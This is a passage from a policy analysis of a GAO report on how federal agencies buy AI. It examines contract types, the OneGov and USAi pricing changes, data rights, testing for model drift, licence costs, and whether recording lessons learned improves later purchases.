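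An unsuccessful purchase may be even harder to write about. To describe the SoKat purchase frankly, VA officials would have had to explain that VA chose a vendor without competition and then decided the product was not worth the money. There is no evidence, though, that they kept quiet for this reason.

These explanations are compatible with GAO's, and requiring agencies to record lessons could help even if the lack of a requirement did not cause the problem. If recording lessons is part of the job, managers have to allow some time for it, and an official who describes a failure is following procedure rather than volunteering bad news. GAO's recommendation is therefore better supported than its explanation of the cause.

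Officials also sometimes learned from experience without being required to. For USAi, GSA reused contract terms that had worked in earlier purchases, and Maven officials tightened their requirements from one contract to the next. In both cases, the knowledge was useful to the agency or programme that already had it. With SoKat and the FEMA model, the people who needed the knowledge were on other teams. A requirement to collect lessons seems most likely to help in cases like these.

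## The different ways agencies buy AI and their trade-offs

GAO found that agencies were still experimenting with ways to buy AI at the end of fiscal year 2025, and said it was "too soon to tell" which methods would work best in which circumstances. Lessons from these purchases are most valuable while the right approach is still largely unknown.

GAO describes the methods by whether the agency or the vendor starts the purchase, whether they sign a FAR contract or another kind of agreement, whether the agency writes a new contract or uses an existing one, and whether it buys AI as a service or a product. GAO did not rank the methods, which would have been hard because these four distinctions allow 16 combinations and it looked closely at only 13 purchases.

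GAO cautions that each acquisition is unique and that what works in one set of circumstances may not work in another. This also casts doubt on the fourth premise, that the lessons are worth having, because one team's lessons would be useless to the next if purchases had nothing in common. Lessons about AI can also go out of date quickly. A senior GSA official compared today's market to search engines in the early 2000s, and advised agencies not to commit to the AI equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves just before a Google overtakes it. A 2023 note on which chatbot was best would be of little use now, but a note on what a vendor charged after its discount ended would probably stay useful for longer.

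### Agency-directed and vendor-driven purchases

In an agency-directed purchase, officials start with a need and look for AI that meets it. FEMA did this when it used the GSA schedule to buy generative AI for its hazard-planning tool. This approach gives officials a chance to work out which AI terms the contract needs. But planning takes time, and the technology may have advanced by the time they finish.

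In a vendor-driven purchase, the vendor introduces the AI and the agency has no specific requirement for it. The clearest example is GSA's maintenance chatbot, which the vendor offered as an extra. GAO's other example is a VA order, placed through the GSA schedule, for medical software with AI capabilities. GAO does not name the software there, but the description fits Persyst, the seizure-detection software in GAO's sample.

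Agencies can get new capabilities sooner this way, particularly when the product is already on the market, but they risk leaving AI terms out of the contract. Costs may then grow unexpectedly, or the model may become less reliable over time, which GAO calls "model drift". GAO does not report that either problem occurred with the chatbot or with Persyst. Errors would be more serious with Persyst, where a missed seizure could harm a patient, than with the chatbot, where a wrong answer about a building is usually a nuisance.

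Unrequested AI can also be hard to evaluate. If GSA never defined what the chatbot was for, its officials will struggle to judge later whether it worked, or whether it would be worth paying for if the vendor began charging extra.

### FAR contracts and other agreements

DHS used a conventional firm-fixed-price order to license facial matching software, including for its airport checks. DOD made some of its most publicised AI purchases outside the FAR. In July 2025 it signed other transaction agreements with four leading AI companies to speed up adoption of advanced AI across the department. Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, so DOD could spend up to $800 million in total, though it may spend much less.

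The Air Force used a less familiar method, a partnership intermediary agreement, for its NIPRGPT chatbot. Under this kind of agreement, a non-profit organisation works with companies and universities on the government's behalf to speed up the transfer and licensing of technology. The Air Force chose the Wright Brothers Institute as its partner and ordered expert help with assessing technology and analysing problems, so it was paying for help with developing a chatbot rather than for a finished one.

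Other transaction agreements can attract companies that do not usually sell to the government. These companies may worry about losing control of their intellectual property, waiting too long for an award, or having to set up a special accounting system for one customer. But GAO found in earlier work that the government risks having less accountability and transparency under these agreements than under a FAR contract. The OMB memo says agencies may need more transparency when AI supports high-impact uses.

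Recorded lessons may be especially useful for other transaction agreements, because officials have to choose the protections themselves. Knowing which ones another team left out and later needed would help them choose.

### New and established contracts

VA wrote a new contract for SoKat's suicide-risk engine after considering products on the GSA schedule and elsewhere. According to OMB guidance, a new contract suits specific needs that require a lot of agency involvement. An agency can order much faster through an established contract because another office has already negotiated the prices and general terms. DOD set up Tradewinds, a purchasing programme that has agreements with multiple vendors, partly for this reason.

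OMB has pushed agencies towards established contracts, directing them in July 2025 to consolidate purchasing through GSA. It said the best candidates for consolidation are simple requirements that are easy to standardise and not tied to a particular mission. A general-purpose chatbot fits this description well, unlike SoKat's engine.

Using an existing contract is faster but gives an agency less control over the terms. FEMA met its deadlines for the hazard-planning tool this way, but the contract limited the AI conditions it could add. The tool has since been retired, as has SoKat's engine, which was bought under a different kind of contract. GAO does not explain why FEMA stopped using its tool, and two cases are too few to show which kind of contract is better.

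### Services and products

Most of the contracts and agreements GAO reviewed in depth were for services, often software as a service, where the vendor runs the program and the agency uses it on demand. GAO concludes that this is often the better way to buy AI, for two reasons. First, AI systems keep learning from new data, so an agency has to keep checking that they are accurate. Second, officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample said that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm.

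GAO's point about learning is too general, because many models do not learn from use. Their parameters stay fixed until the vendor releases a new version. Results can still change if the vendor replaces the model or the agency gives it data unlike its training data. FEMA officials expected unfamiliar data to affect their damage-assessment model's results. Agencies therefore need to keep testing, however they buy AI.

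This doesn't mean agencies should always buy a service. A vendor under contract to maintain a model can correct it more easily, but it may also be able to replace the model while the agency is relying on it. An agency that installs a fixed version has more control over when the software changes, but it may have to find and fix problems itself. OMB encourages agencies to plan how they will check a vendor's work under both kinds of contract, which seems right.

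### How OneGov prices changed

GSA's OneGov deals show that agencies can learn a lesson from a purchase well after making it. GSA launched the OneGov strategy in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. In the first OneGov AI deal, which GSA announced that August, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Other companies followed with similar or lower prices, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. The current prices below come from GSA's web page *Buy SI*, last updated on November 25, 2026.

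| Company | Original offer | Price in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for one year | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency for one year | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency through 2026 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, is also on the list at $0.25 per agency until March 2027.

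OpenAI was the first to change its pricing method. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reported in September 2026 on its move from a flat fee to charges based on use. Anthropic's new deal followed on October 27 and replaced one that GSA had already extended, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Neither company requires a minimum purchase.

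AI companies measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. An agency whose staff use $2 million worth of tokens a year at the normal price would now pay $1 million to OpenAI or $1.2 million to Anthropic, compared with $1 under the first offers.

The bill is also harder to predict because it depends on how much employees use the tool. Even with a 50% discount, an agency would pay more if the company raised its normal rate, unless the agreement capped that rate. GSA promises "stable, discounted pricing" for the 27 months of the OpenAI deal, but its announcement does not mention a cap.

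### The dispute over lock-in and savings

Critics had expected prices to rise and worried mainly that agencies would by then find it hard to leave. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, made this case in a March 2026 paper and at a webinar that August, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). She does not think the deals necessarily create technical lock-in, where an agency's systems work only with one product. She sees the problem as people getting used to a tool and building their work around it. At the webinar, she said that having to destroy her personal Claude account, which is full of projects, would make her weep.

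On this view, an agency has the most bargaining power before it accepts the cheap offer, and loses much of it over the following year. Tillipman points out that the FAR warns against below-cost prices because a company may accept an early loss and expect to recover it later. She advised agencies to use the promotional period to secure their terms and the ability to walk away.

Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, accused the companies of trying to lock agencies in. He told FedScoop that agencies would build infrastructure and working routines around a product that cost almost nothing, then find it too slow and expensive to remove once the price went up. He also doubted that one general agreement could replace a contract written for a particular agency's needs, or that an agency could hold a vendor to its obligations with GSA's contracting officers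 as intermediaries.

The worry about cheap offers has some precedent. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compared the deals to the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered government customers after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and drew the lesson that free offers still come with costs.

Agencies could not easily find out in advance what renewal would cost. In August 2026, a month before three of the deals were due to end, the public renewal terms gave little detail. FedScoop found that Google's reseller told customers they would have to renew at a price per user, without giving a simple figure, while OpenAI's reseller referred to tiers based on the number of users. Anthropic's listing gave only the date access would end. OpenAI and Anthropic then adopted token pricing, so an agency that had budgeted from OpenAI's published terms would have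 planned for charges based on the number of users rather than on tokens.

GSA replied in part that the low prices had worked as intended. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's acquisition service, said agencies had wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Lawrence Hale, another GSA official, said the agency had deliberately put time limits on the first deals and would look at demand, performance and the market before deciding what came next. Hale also denied that GSA stands between agencies and vendors, saying agencies still work directly with the companies and their partners on implementation and support.

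The other part is bargaining power. Stanton argues that when agencies negotiate separately, they duplicate work, get different terms for the same product and lose the leverage of buying as one government. Many agency technology officials agree. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, called using OneGov a "no-brainer", though that purchase was for cloud computing, not a chatbot.

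GSA says OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion in total, including about $1.4 billion from the AI deals, which it says have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. That is about $400 in AI savings per employee. GSA does not explain in its announcement how it calculated the savings, but a figure this large could only come from comparing the promotional price with the normal price of the same access.

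That is a fair measure for an agency that would have bought the tools at full price, but if an agency would have bought fewer licences, or none, most of the "saving" is money it would never have spent. GSA chose usage pricing for USAi, its own platform, because it did not expect most employees to use it extensively. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that some agencies may have used OneGov prices to bargain over their own contracts, according to Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). GSA's figure would not include those savings, which is a reason to think it is too low.

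Critics have so far been right about the price of two of the most popular products, but it is less clear that agencies are locked in. The new deals have no minimum spend, so an agency can reduce its use or stop without breaking a commitment, and three competing products still cost less than $1 per agency. Some agencies have also moved people between products. The Department of Transportation moved its first users to Google's office software in about 22 days, according to GSA, with around 50,000 more to follow. But it signed a five-year, $89 million contract to do so, which shows that a OneGov discount can lead to a large commitment. A better test of lock-in would be how many agencies left OpenAI or Anthropic when the prices changed, and whether those that stayed had seriously considered leaving.

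GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* links to a later story headlined "GAO Warns Agencies of Hidden Costs in GSA's OneGov AI Deals", with a one-line summary that mentions long-term costs, token-based pricing and expiring discounts. GAO's April 2026 report on AI acquisitions contains no such warning, so the story presumably refers to something else that GAO published or said.

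Earlier experience with cloud computing, which is also often billed by use, suggests that the warning is reasonable. GAO (2026) reported in June that officials at 17 of 24 agencies said they had to change how they managed IT to control cloud costs. GSA now advises AI buyers to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly because costs can grow quickly.

This is sound advice, but an agency also needs to know where to set the limit. Agencies that moved to token pricing in October are now finding out how many tokens a typical office uses, which tasks are expensive, and whether employees accept a cheaper model or a cap. Smeltzer told FedScoop that GSA looks at which offers worked and which "may not have taken flight so much" before making new ones, but the agencies and vendors hold most of the details of daily use. Agencies using Google, xAI or Perplexity at the promotional price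 will need those details by February or March 2027, when they may face the same change.

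## Six difficulties in buying AI and what officials learned from them

GAO found that officials had six difficulties in common when they bought AI: predicting costs, getting access to experts, securing rights over data and intellectual property, waiting for slow contracts, defining requirements, and testing. Officials had learned something from each difficulty, and what they learned is the main evidence for the fourth premise, that the lessons are worth having.

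GAO's auditors interviewed officials at all five agencies, kept the problems that came up at a majority of them, grouped the most common into six areas, and then confirmed that each area was a problem at all five. This method would have excluded a problem raised at only one or two agencies, however costly it was. The six areas are therefore a good guide to the problems buyers have in common, which partly answers the worry that every AI purchase is too unusual for others to learn much from.

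GAO also found a matching provision in the OMB memo for each area. OMB has already told officials to define their requirements clearly, for example, so a repository entry repeating that advice would add nothing. The lessons worth recording are more specific than the memo, such as which right an agency forgot to secure or what a licence would have cost across a whole fleet.

GAO used two programmes, Maven and USAi, as examples of what agencies did about the difficulties. Its Maven lessons come from NGA's imagery programme, which is easy to confuse with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data from many sources to speed up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the platform's users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September.

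GSA launched USAi in August 2025 and described it as a free way for agencies to try models from several companies before deciding what to buy. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk (2026).

In both cases, officials were describing their own programmes and had some interest in making them look well run. GAO drew on agency documents as well as interviews, but it reports almost no results, such as how often Maven's vendors met the stricter terms in their later contracts. The lessons also concern how to buy AI, not how well it works, so an agency could follow all of them and still end up with a model that misses targets or gives wrong answers.

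### Access to experts

The officials buying VA's Automated Decision Support, which helps assess benefits claims, had trouble setting evaluation factors because they lacked enough technical expertise. Evaluation factors are the criteria an agency uses to compare vendors' offers. Poor criteria can do lasting damage because they determine who wins the contract. For instance, if an agency only asks whether a vendor has experience with machine learning, almost every vendor will qualify. An expert might instead ask each vendor to extract dates and diagnoses from badly scanned medical records, which would quickly distinguish the stronger vendors from the weaker ones.

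VA officials concluded that they needed the right experts in the award phase. DHS's cybersecurity agency also needs experts after the award, to oversee the vendor of its network anomaly system. Its officials were among those who said a lack of experts had caused delays. An agency that borrows an expert for a few days to help choose a vendor may therefore lack one again when it has to judge the vendor's work.

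To address this, OMB requires agencies to be able to convene a team of officials from different fields for an AI purchase. OMB wants the team to list risks early and match its effort to the complexity of the purchase. But an agency with no data scientists could assemble a team that follows the guidance and still be unable to write good technical criteria.

Maven's officials told GAO that they had built a network of teams that included computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers. GSA's chief officers for AI, information, privacy and cybersecurity worked closely together on USAi. Both programmes probably had access to more technical staff than a typical buyer, so a small agency may struggle to apply this lesson.

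The VA team's experience could be more useful to such an agency if the team recorded it in enough detail. A list of the criteria officials tried, noting which ones failed to distinguish between vendors, would partly make up for another buyer's lack of an expert.

### Data rights

FEMA could not share the outputs of its damage-assessment model with other federal agencies or states because it had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. FEMA officials told GAO that sharing such data would be key to supporting disaster recovery as AI takes on a larger role. A state emergency office, for example, might use the damage map to decide where to send its inspectors first.

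This mistake is usually hard to correct after the award, when the agency has to negotiate with a vendor that knows the agency needs the right and cannot buy it elsewhere.

This lesson about rights would probably have stayed useful longer than FEMA's unrecorded feedback about the model's accuracy. The vendor might have fixed the trouble with dwellings in the next version, but the lesson would apply to any later contract for damage maps, whatever the model.

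OMB's rules on data rights require contracts to state clearly what the government and the vendor each own. Contracts must also permanently prohibit the vendor from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data, or on the outputs, unless the agency explicitly consents. OMB also says agencies' processes should limit what data a vendor keeps and ensure that an agency can use the components it needs to run and monitor a system for as long as necessary.

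Most of these rules protect the agency's data from the vendor or keep the system running. FEMA's problem was different because the agency itself could not pass the outputs on. OMB also wants agencies to match licence rights to the intended use of the AI, but this would have helped FEMA only if someone had listed sharing with states as an intended use. Based on FEMA's experience, officials can also ask before any award who outside the agency will need the outputs.

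Maven's officials had trouble deciding how many rights to ask for. They wanted enough to let other vendors compete for later work. An agency with too few rights may be able to hire only the original vendor to maintain or improve a system, but asking for too many may mean paying for rights it never uses or discouraging companies from bidding.

NGA held a two-day summit on the subject for legal, programme and contracting staff. Officials said afterwards that they still needed more training on intellectual property clauses for AI contracts, though they reported writing more specific terms into later ones. A standard clause from a repository is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself. It would be more useful with a note explaining which rights the agency gave up and why.

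Some officials who led more established acquisitions told GAO that the government should prioritize owning the data over acquiring the algorithm. The likely reason is that an agency with good data can hire another company to train a new model, whereas an algorithm is of limited use without data. GAO had previously found a similar problem with weapons, where DOD reported lower readiness and higher upkeep costs when it lacked the data rights it needed.

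For USAi, GSA addressed part of the problem through the platform's design as well as contract terms. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the companies that supply the models have no access to employees' prompts, the responses or uploaded documents, so they cannot train on that data. Each agency, rather than the USAi team, is responsible for managing its own users' data.

The policy, written for the free trial, also provides for automatic deletion of an agency's logs after a limited period. This is sensible for privacy, but an agency that wants to learn from its employees' questions has to do so fairly soon.

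### Slow contracts

Senior VA leaders told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award. They blamed market research requirements and an approval process that can take up to a year, and said agencies are no longer buying innovation at this pace.

GAO cites Stanford researchers who found that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 28-fold in two years. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but officials who chose a particular model at the start of a two-year process would very likely receive an outdated one.

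The problem continues after the contract is awarded. Officials of Project Linchpin, the Army's AI infrastructure programme, said that the Army traditionally develops a system for five years and then moves to operations and maintenance, which does not reflect how AI works. An AI system may need new data, new tests and a new model at any point, so its development has no clear end.

FEMA met its deadlines for Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities, a hazard-planning tool, by using an existing contract. But the contract's terms did not let officials require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features.

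Using an existing contract therefore saved FEMA's officials time but left them with a testing problem. The lesson for other buyers is to check whether an existing contract allows testing before ordering under it. OMB now requires AI contracts to let agencies monitor and evaluate systems regularly, but older contracts may lack such a term.

OMB's matching provision is weaker here than in the other areas. OMB gave GSA 100 days to plan guides to the possible ways to buy AI, including their benefits and drawbacks. It also strongly encourages agencies to specify the results they want, so that needless detail does not delay or narrow a purchase. A guide could help an official find a faster route, but it would not shorten VA's approval process. Some of OMB's other provisions, such as testing proposals before an award, may lengthen a purchase, though often for good reason.

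Maven's remedy was Agile development, in which a team delivers software in small pieces and adjusts its plans as users respond. Its officials met weekly to plan and worked in 90-day "sprints". This gets working software to users sooner once a vendor is under contract, but GAO does not report that it shortened the time needed to award a contract, so it does not quite address VA's complaint either.

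USAi comes closer, because GSA deals with the vendors and other agencies join afterwards. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports that Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said the platform saves agencies the months it takes to get an authority to operate, the formal approval needed before running a system. Palmer also said that AI advances so fast that long trials can become pointless, and that separate pilots had left agencies solving the same problems repeatedly. He was promoting a service that agencies now have to pay for, but his argument is plausible for general-purpose chatbots. An agency that needs a specialised model for damaged buildings would probably still have to buy it separately.

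### Unclear requirements

DOD first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. NGA officials then found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliverables that Agile development needs. If a contract requires only help with analysing imagery, a vendor that delivers a weak model two weeks late may not have breached it.

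NGA officials told GAO that they were adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts, so that they could compare what vendors delivered with what users needed.

DOD may not have been able to define everything at the start, because officials may not know what accuracy they can reasonably demand of a new technology until they have tried it. They may have learned this through Maven's early contracts. A later buyer of similar technology could skip that stage by starting from Maven's metrics. This is a strong case for recording lessons, provided that DOD could share the metrics without revealing too much about how it finds targets.

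OMB says the government must communicate clear and specific requirements, and strongly encourages agencies to base them on results. For example, an agency buying a model to analyze imagery might specify what share of vehicles the model must find in a set of test images, but not how many engineers should work on it.

An agency can also pay a vendor more for good results, but OMB warns officials to consider whether the metrics reflect what the mission needs. For instance, a vendor that earned a bonus for finding more vehicles could raise its score by marking anything that looked slightly like one, and analysts would then spend their time rejecting false alarms. A useful record would include metrics that failed as well as those that worked.

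VA's Automated Decision Support had trouble with contract terms too. Officials said VA's standard language for AI was outdated, and that its standard security terms did not protect veterans' information well enough. They were working on more comprehensive terms, and told GAO that government-wide standard language would help them hold vendors accountable for security risks.

GSA could do this more easily for USAi by reusing terms from its earlier AI purchases, including ones that defined the service it expected. GAO does not report whether those terms would have met VA's security needs. Still, VA was writing its own contract language when GSA already had tested language to reuse. A shared repository could reduce this kind of duplication. The AI acquisition rules that GSA issued in autumn 2026 may also meet some of the demand for standard terms.

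### Testing and model drift

Model drift can happen even if nobody changes the software. A model learns patterns from examples collected up to a certain date, and those patterns may later stop holding. A model that reads benefits claims may make more mistakes after an agency redesigns the form, and one that looks for unusual network traffic may raise false alarms once employees start using a new video service. Users may not notice, because the model's answers still look much the same as before.

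To detect drift, officials need recent cases whose right answers they know. Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 claims right when an agency buys it (these figures are invented). A year later, it would still get about 90% of those claims right, because neither the model nor the claims have changed. If it gets only 80% of 500 new claims right, its accuracy on current work has probably fallen.

Old test cases are still useful when a vendor replaces the model, because officials can compare the two versions on the same questions. An agency therefore needs to keep its original test and add to it regularly, which takes time from technical experts who are already scarce.

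When agencies evaluate a system independently, OMB requires them to use data they have defined themselves. The vendor should not have access to these data, which should be as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. A vendor with access could train its model on the test cases or keep adjusting it until it passed. Officials would then learn little from a high score about how the model would handle new cases.

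OMB also requires vendors to give agencies the access and time they need for independent evaluations. An agency may let the vendor do the testing where that is more appropriate, but it must watch the tests closely and ask for results detailed enough to verify. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short.

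The memo is firmer on early testing than GAO's summary suggests. GAO writes that agencies "are encouraged to" test proposed AI before an award. Under the memo, they "must, to the greatest extent practicable," test vendors' proposed solutions. The qualification leaves officials some discretion, but they would need a reason to skip the test.

Choosing the right test is still difficult. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services are varied and complex. Each agency has to devise or choose tests for its own purposes, so a record of a test that exposed a weakness could save another agency considerable work.

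Maven's officials said they awarded relatively small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. An agency that does this pays for some work it will not use, but it can compare products on its own task before depending on one. VA's pilot of the suicide-risk engine had a similar benefit, because VA could stop before putting the engine into production.

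GSA runs a set of performance tests on leading models for USAi and tracks the results over time. Its officials told GAO that this is critical for deciding whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. They also reported testing reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for the platform, and said that high-impact uses need further testing and continued monitoring.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed an agreement to support USAi's evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. Agencies that use the platform can also run the USAi team's own tests, according to GSA's *Console*. This is a practical way to share knowledge because agencies get a tool they can use immediately instead of a description of what someone else did. Model companies cannot see prompts on USAi, so an agency could probably test a model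 there without revealing the questions to the vendor.

However, a model that does well on GSA's general tests may still misread a veteran's medical file or a local flood plan, so an agency would also need to test it on cases from its own work.

### The cost of licences and infrastructure

The Army received a proposal to license AI for its XM-30 combat vehicles at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Officials told GAO that the licences would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. They rejected the proposal and were looking for cheaper ways to license AI for the fleet.

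GAO does not give the size of the planned fleet, but dividing $500 million by $300,000 implies that the Army was assuming more than about 1,660 vehicles. With the same fleet and price, it would have paid more than $5 billion over ten years.

Licences for a small trial of ten vehicles would have cost about $3 million a year, which might have seemed reasonable for advanced targeting software. Because the vendor had quoted a clear price, officials could calculate the cost for the full fleet, see that it was prohibitive, and reject the offer.

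The lesson for other buyers is to work out the cost at full scale before a trial makes them depend on a product. They might also negotiate a fee for the whole fleet, or a price per vehicle that falls as they add vehicles. The vendor may have had large development costs to recover, and GAO reports only the Army's account of the proposal, so the figures do not show what a fair price would have been.

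Project Linchpin's officials warned that government buyers often consider only the cost of training a model and overlook the cost of the infrastructure needed to support it over time, such as cloud services and computing power. Programmes more used to buying hardware find it hard to predict how these costs will change. An agency may therefore be able to afford to buy an AI system but not to keep it running.

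DOD has since had larger problems with computing power. In September 2026, James Mazol, a senior DOD research official, called it one of the department's biggest challenges, Harper reported. Mazol said that DOD cannot train a model on classified data with computing power from commercial data centres, and that its specialised requirements are very expensive. DOD is asking Congress to fund government-owned data centres run by contractors. A buyer who based the budget for a classified system on ordinary commercial prices would probably set it much too low.

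OMB says solicitations should generally include provisions on clear licensing terms and transparent pricing. It also suggests pricing practices agencies can favour when comparing offers, such as publishing uniform prices and not requiring a minimum spend. After the award, OMB recommends periodic reviews, which should also consider operating and maintenance costs.

Maven's officials said they studied AI costs over time to produce a comprehensive estimate that included the cost of sustaining the system. This follows Linchpin's advice, and the estimate could be very useful to another DOD programme. But GAO does not report any of the amounts, so other buyers learn from its published account that they should study long-term costs but get no figure to start from.

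### Why GSA chose usage pricing for USAi

Per-user licences waste money when most people rarely use a tool, and GSA expected that pattern of use with USAi. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office with 1,000 employees can either buy unlimited-use licences at $20 per user per month or pay a platform fee of $30,000 a year plus the cost of whatever its employees use.

At first, 100 employees use the tool regularly, at a cost of $15 each per month. Another 300 use it occasionally, at $1 each, and the remaining 600 never open it. Usage costs $1,800 a month, or $21,600 a year, and the platform fee brings the total to $51,600. Licences for everyone would cost $240,000.

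Then the 100 regular users start giving the AI long automated tasks, such as checking thousands of documents, and the cost of their usage rises to $200 each per month. Usage for the whole office now costs $20,300 a month, and the yearly total with the fee is $273,600.

| Way of paying | Yearly cost at first | Yearly cost with automated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for all 1,000 employees | $240,000 | $240,000 |
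| Licences for the 400 who use the tool | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Licences for the 100 regular users only | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Platform fee plus usage | $51,600 | $273,600 |

At first, usage pricing costs the office much less than licences for everyone. Licences for only the regular users would cost even less, although the 300 occasional users would lose access. But the office does not know who its regular users will be before a trial. Usage pricing is therefore most attractive while an agency is finding out who needs the tool. After a year of data, the agency might do better with a few licences.

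GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, similarly said in May 2026 that nobody knew the return on giving every employee a chatbot, according to MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027* (2026). He said GSA had opened USAi widely to collect data on the question. The data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users, which Whitman took as a reason to pay for consumption instead of flat-rate licences.

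Whitman also warned about the risk in the last column of the table, that costs "can get out of hand real quick" when agencies connect their own software directly to a model. Whitman wants agencies to control these costs centrally. USAi's console lets them track costs in real time. GSA also told GAO that it prices use by complexity, so an agency does not pay for advanced features when an employee asks a simple question.

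USAi itself is no longer free. Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported in April that GSA would soon start charging, and Will's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026) reported that the new pricing appeared on GSA's website around the start of September. In late November, GSA listed the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", where "passthrough" presumably means that GSA charges agencies what the model companies charge it.

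GSA's public pages do not give the amount of the fee or the usage rates. According to *Partnerships*, a page on GSA's USAi website, the free trial has ended and GSA is still setting the rates for a general service.

The size of the fee will matter most to small agencies, which would have to pay it no matter how little their employees used the platform. GSA announced in September that OpenAI's OneGov deal has no platform fee, so an agency that only wants ChatGPT might pay less by buying it that way. USAi offers models from several companies, along with GSA's testing and security work, and an agency might reasonably pay extra for these. But until GSA publishes its rates, an agency cannot work out its own version of the table, even if it knows how much its employees use the platform.

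## Whether recording lessons changes later purchases

GAO had the least evidence for the fifth premise, that recording and sharing lessons would prevent mistakes. Officials at every selected agency told its auditors that lessons from other buyers would help them, and the people running Maven and USAi described how they had used their own lessons. But nobody measured whether an agency bought AI any better after reading about another agency's purchase. GAO could hardly have measured this, because none of the four agencies had a system for collecting lessons.

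Other parts of the government have had such systems for decades, and auditors have examined several. Most collected many lessons, but few people used them. Results were better where someone had the job of analysing the records and the authority to change how others worked.

### From a record to a changed decision

The most detailed account of how a lessons-learned process should work is in GAO's *Federal Real Property Security* (2012), a review of how agencies learn from attacks on federal buildings. GAO combined a description from its own earlier work with one from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the unit that studies the Army's exercises and operations. It then added what it had found in the literature and in early interviews. The process has eight steps:

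1. Collect information about what happened, for example from written forms or interviews.
2. Analyse it to find the root causes.
3. Validate the lesson by having experts check that it is right and how widely it applies.
4. Store it where people can find it.
5. Share it, either by sending it to people who need it or by letting them search for it.
6. Decide whether applying the lesson is worth the money.
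7. Observe whether people actually change what they do.
8. Evaluate whether the process as a whole is worth its cost.

Police in Rome went through several of these steps after a riot in 2010. They concluded that a large force in full protective gear may have provoked the crowd, and afterwards kept riot police away from the buildings where people protest. GAO staff watched a later protest that stayed peaceful, which is encouraging but only one example.

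Of the 29 law enforcement, security and safety agencies that GAO reviewed, only the State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security had a formal programme for learning lessons about physical security. The bureau made videos about attacks on American embassies and consulates, using real footage and re-enactments, and sent them to every regional security officer.

GAO asked for much less in 2026. Its recommendations do not specify who should check the lessons officials submit, and they would not require anyone to consult GSA's repository before buying AI, though OMB's advice on market research suggests doing so. The report's subtitle is "Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned", but GAO recommended requiring agencies only to collect them.

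VA's abandoned suicide-risk engine, SoKat, is a useful case for seeing where the process could break down. Suppose that officials had tried to follow all eight steps:

| Step | What it would have involved | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Recording the engine's accuracy, price and demands on staff | The team moves to other work before anyone asks |
| Analyse | Working out whether the model or the price was the problem | Officials write only that it was poor value |
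| Validate | Asking data scientists whether the result would hold for other texts, such as clinical notes | The experts have no time |
| Store | Filing the entry under suicide prevention and text analysis | It sits under the vendor's name, which later buyers have no reason to search for |
| Share | Sending it to VA's other suicide-prevention teams | VA leaves them to find it |
| Decide | A later team sets a minimum improvement that a new tool must achieve | That team has already signed its contract |
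| Observe | Checking whether later pilots set such a minimum | Nobody has the job |
| Evaluate | Comparing the work of writing entries with the money they saved | A purchase that never happened leaves no record |

The second step probably matters most, because another buyer can do little with VA's judgment of the engine unless the entry includes the figures behind it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that VA receives 100,000 survey responses a year, and that 500 of them come from veterans at real risk. The old software flags 4,000 responses and finds 400 of the 500 veterans. The new engine flags 2,000 responses, finds 420, and costs $500,000 more a year. Crisis line staff would have 2,000 fewer responses to read, and VA would find 20 more veterans at an extra cost of $25,000 each, ignoring the staff time saved.

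VA might reasonably decide to spend the money on something else. But if the engine worked equally well on clinical notes, a team with a million of them to search would find 200 more veterans for the same fixed price, or $2,500 each. If that team had read only that the engine was not worth the extra cost, it might have dropped a good idea. An entry with so little detail can therefore do some harm as well as being useless.

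### NASA's lessons database

NASA's experience is the closest to a test of GAO's remedy. By 2001 its lessons database, the Lessons Learned Information System, held more than 900 entries. NASA's rules directed project managers to consult it before major milestones and to submit any significant lessons. These written requirements went further than what GAO has asked of the four agencies.

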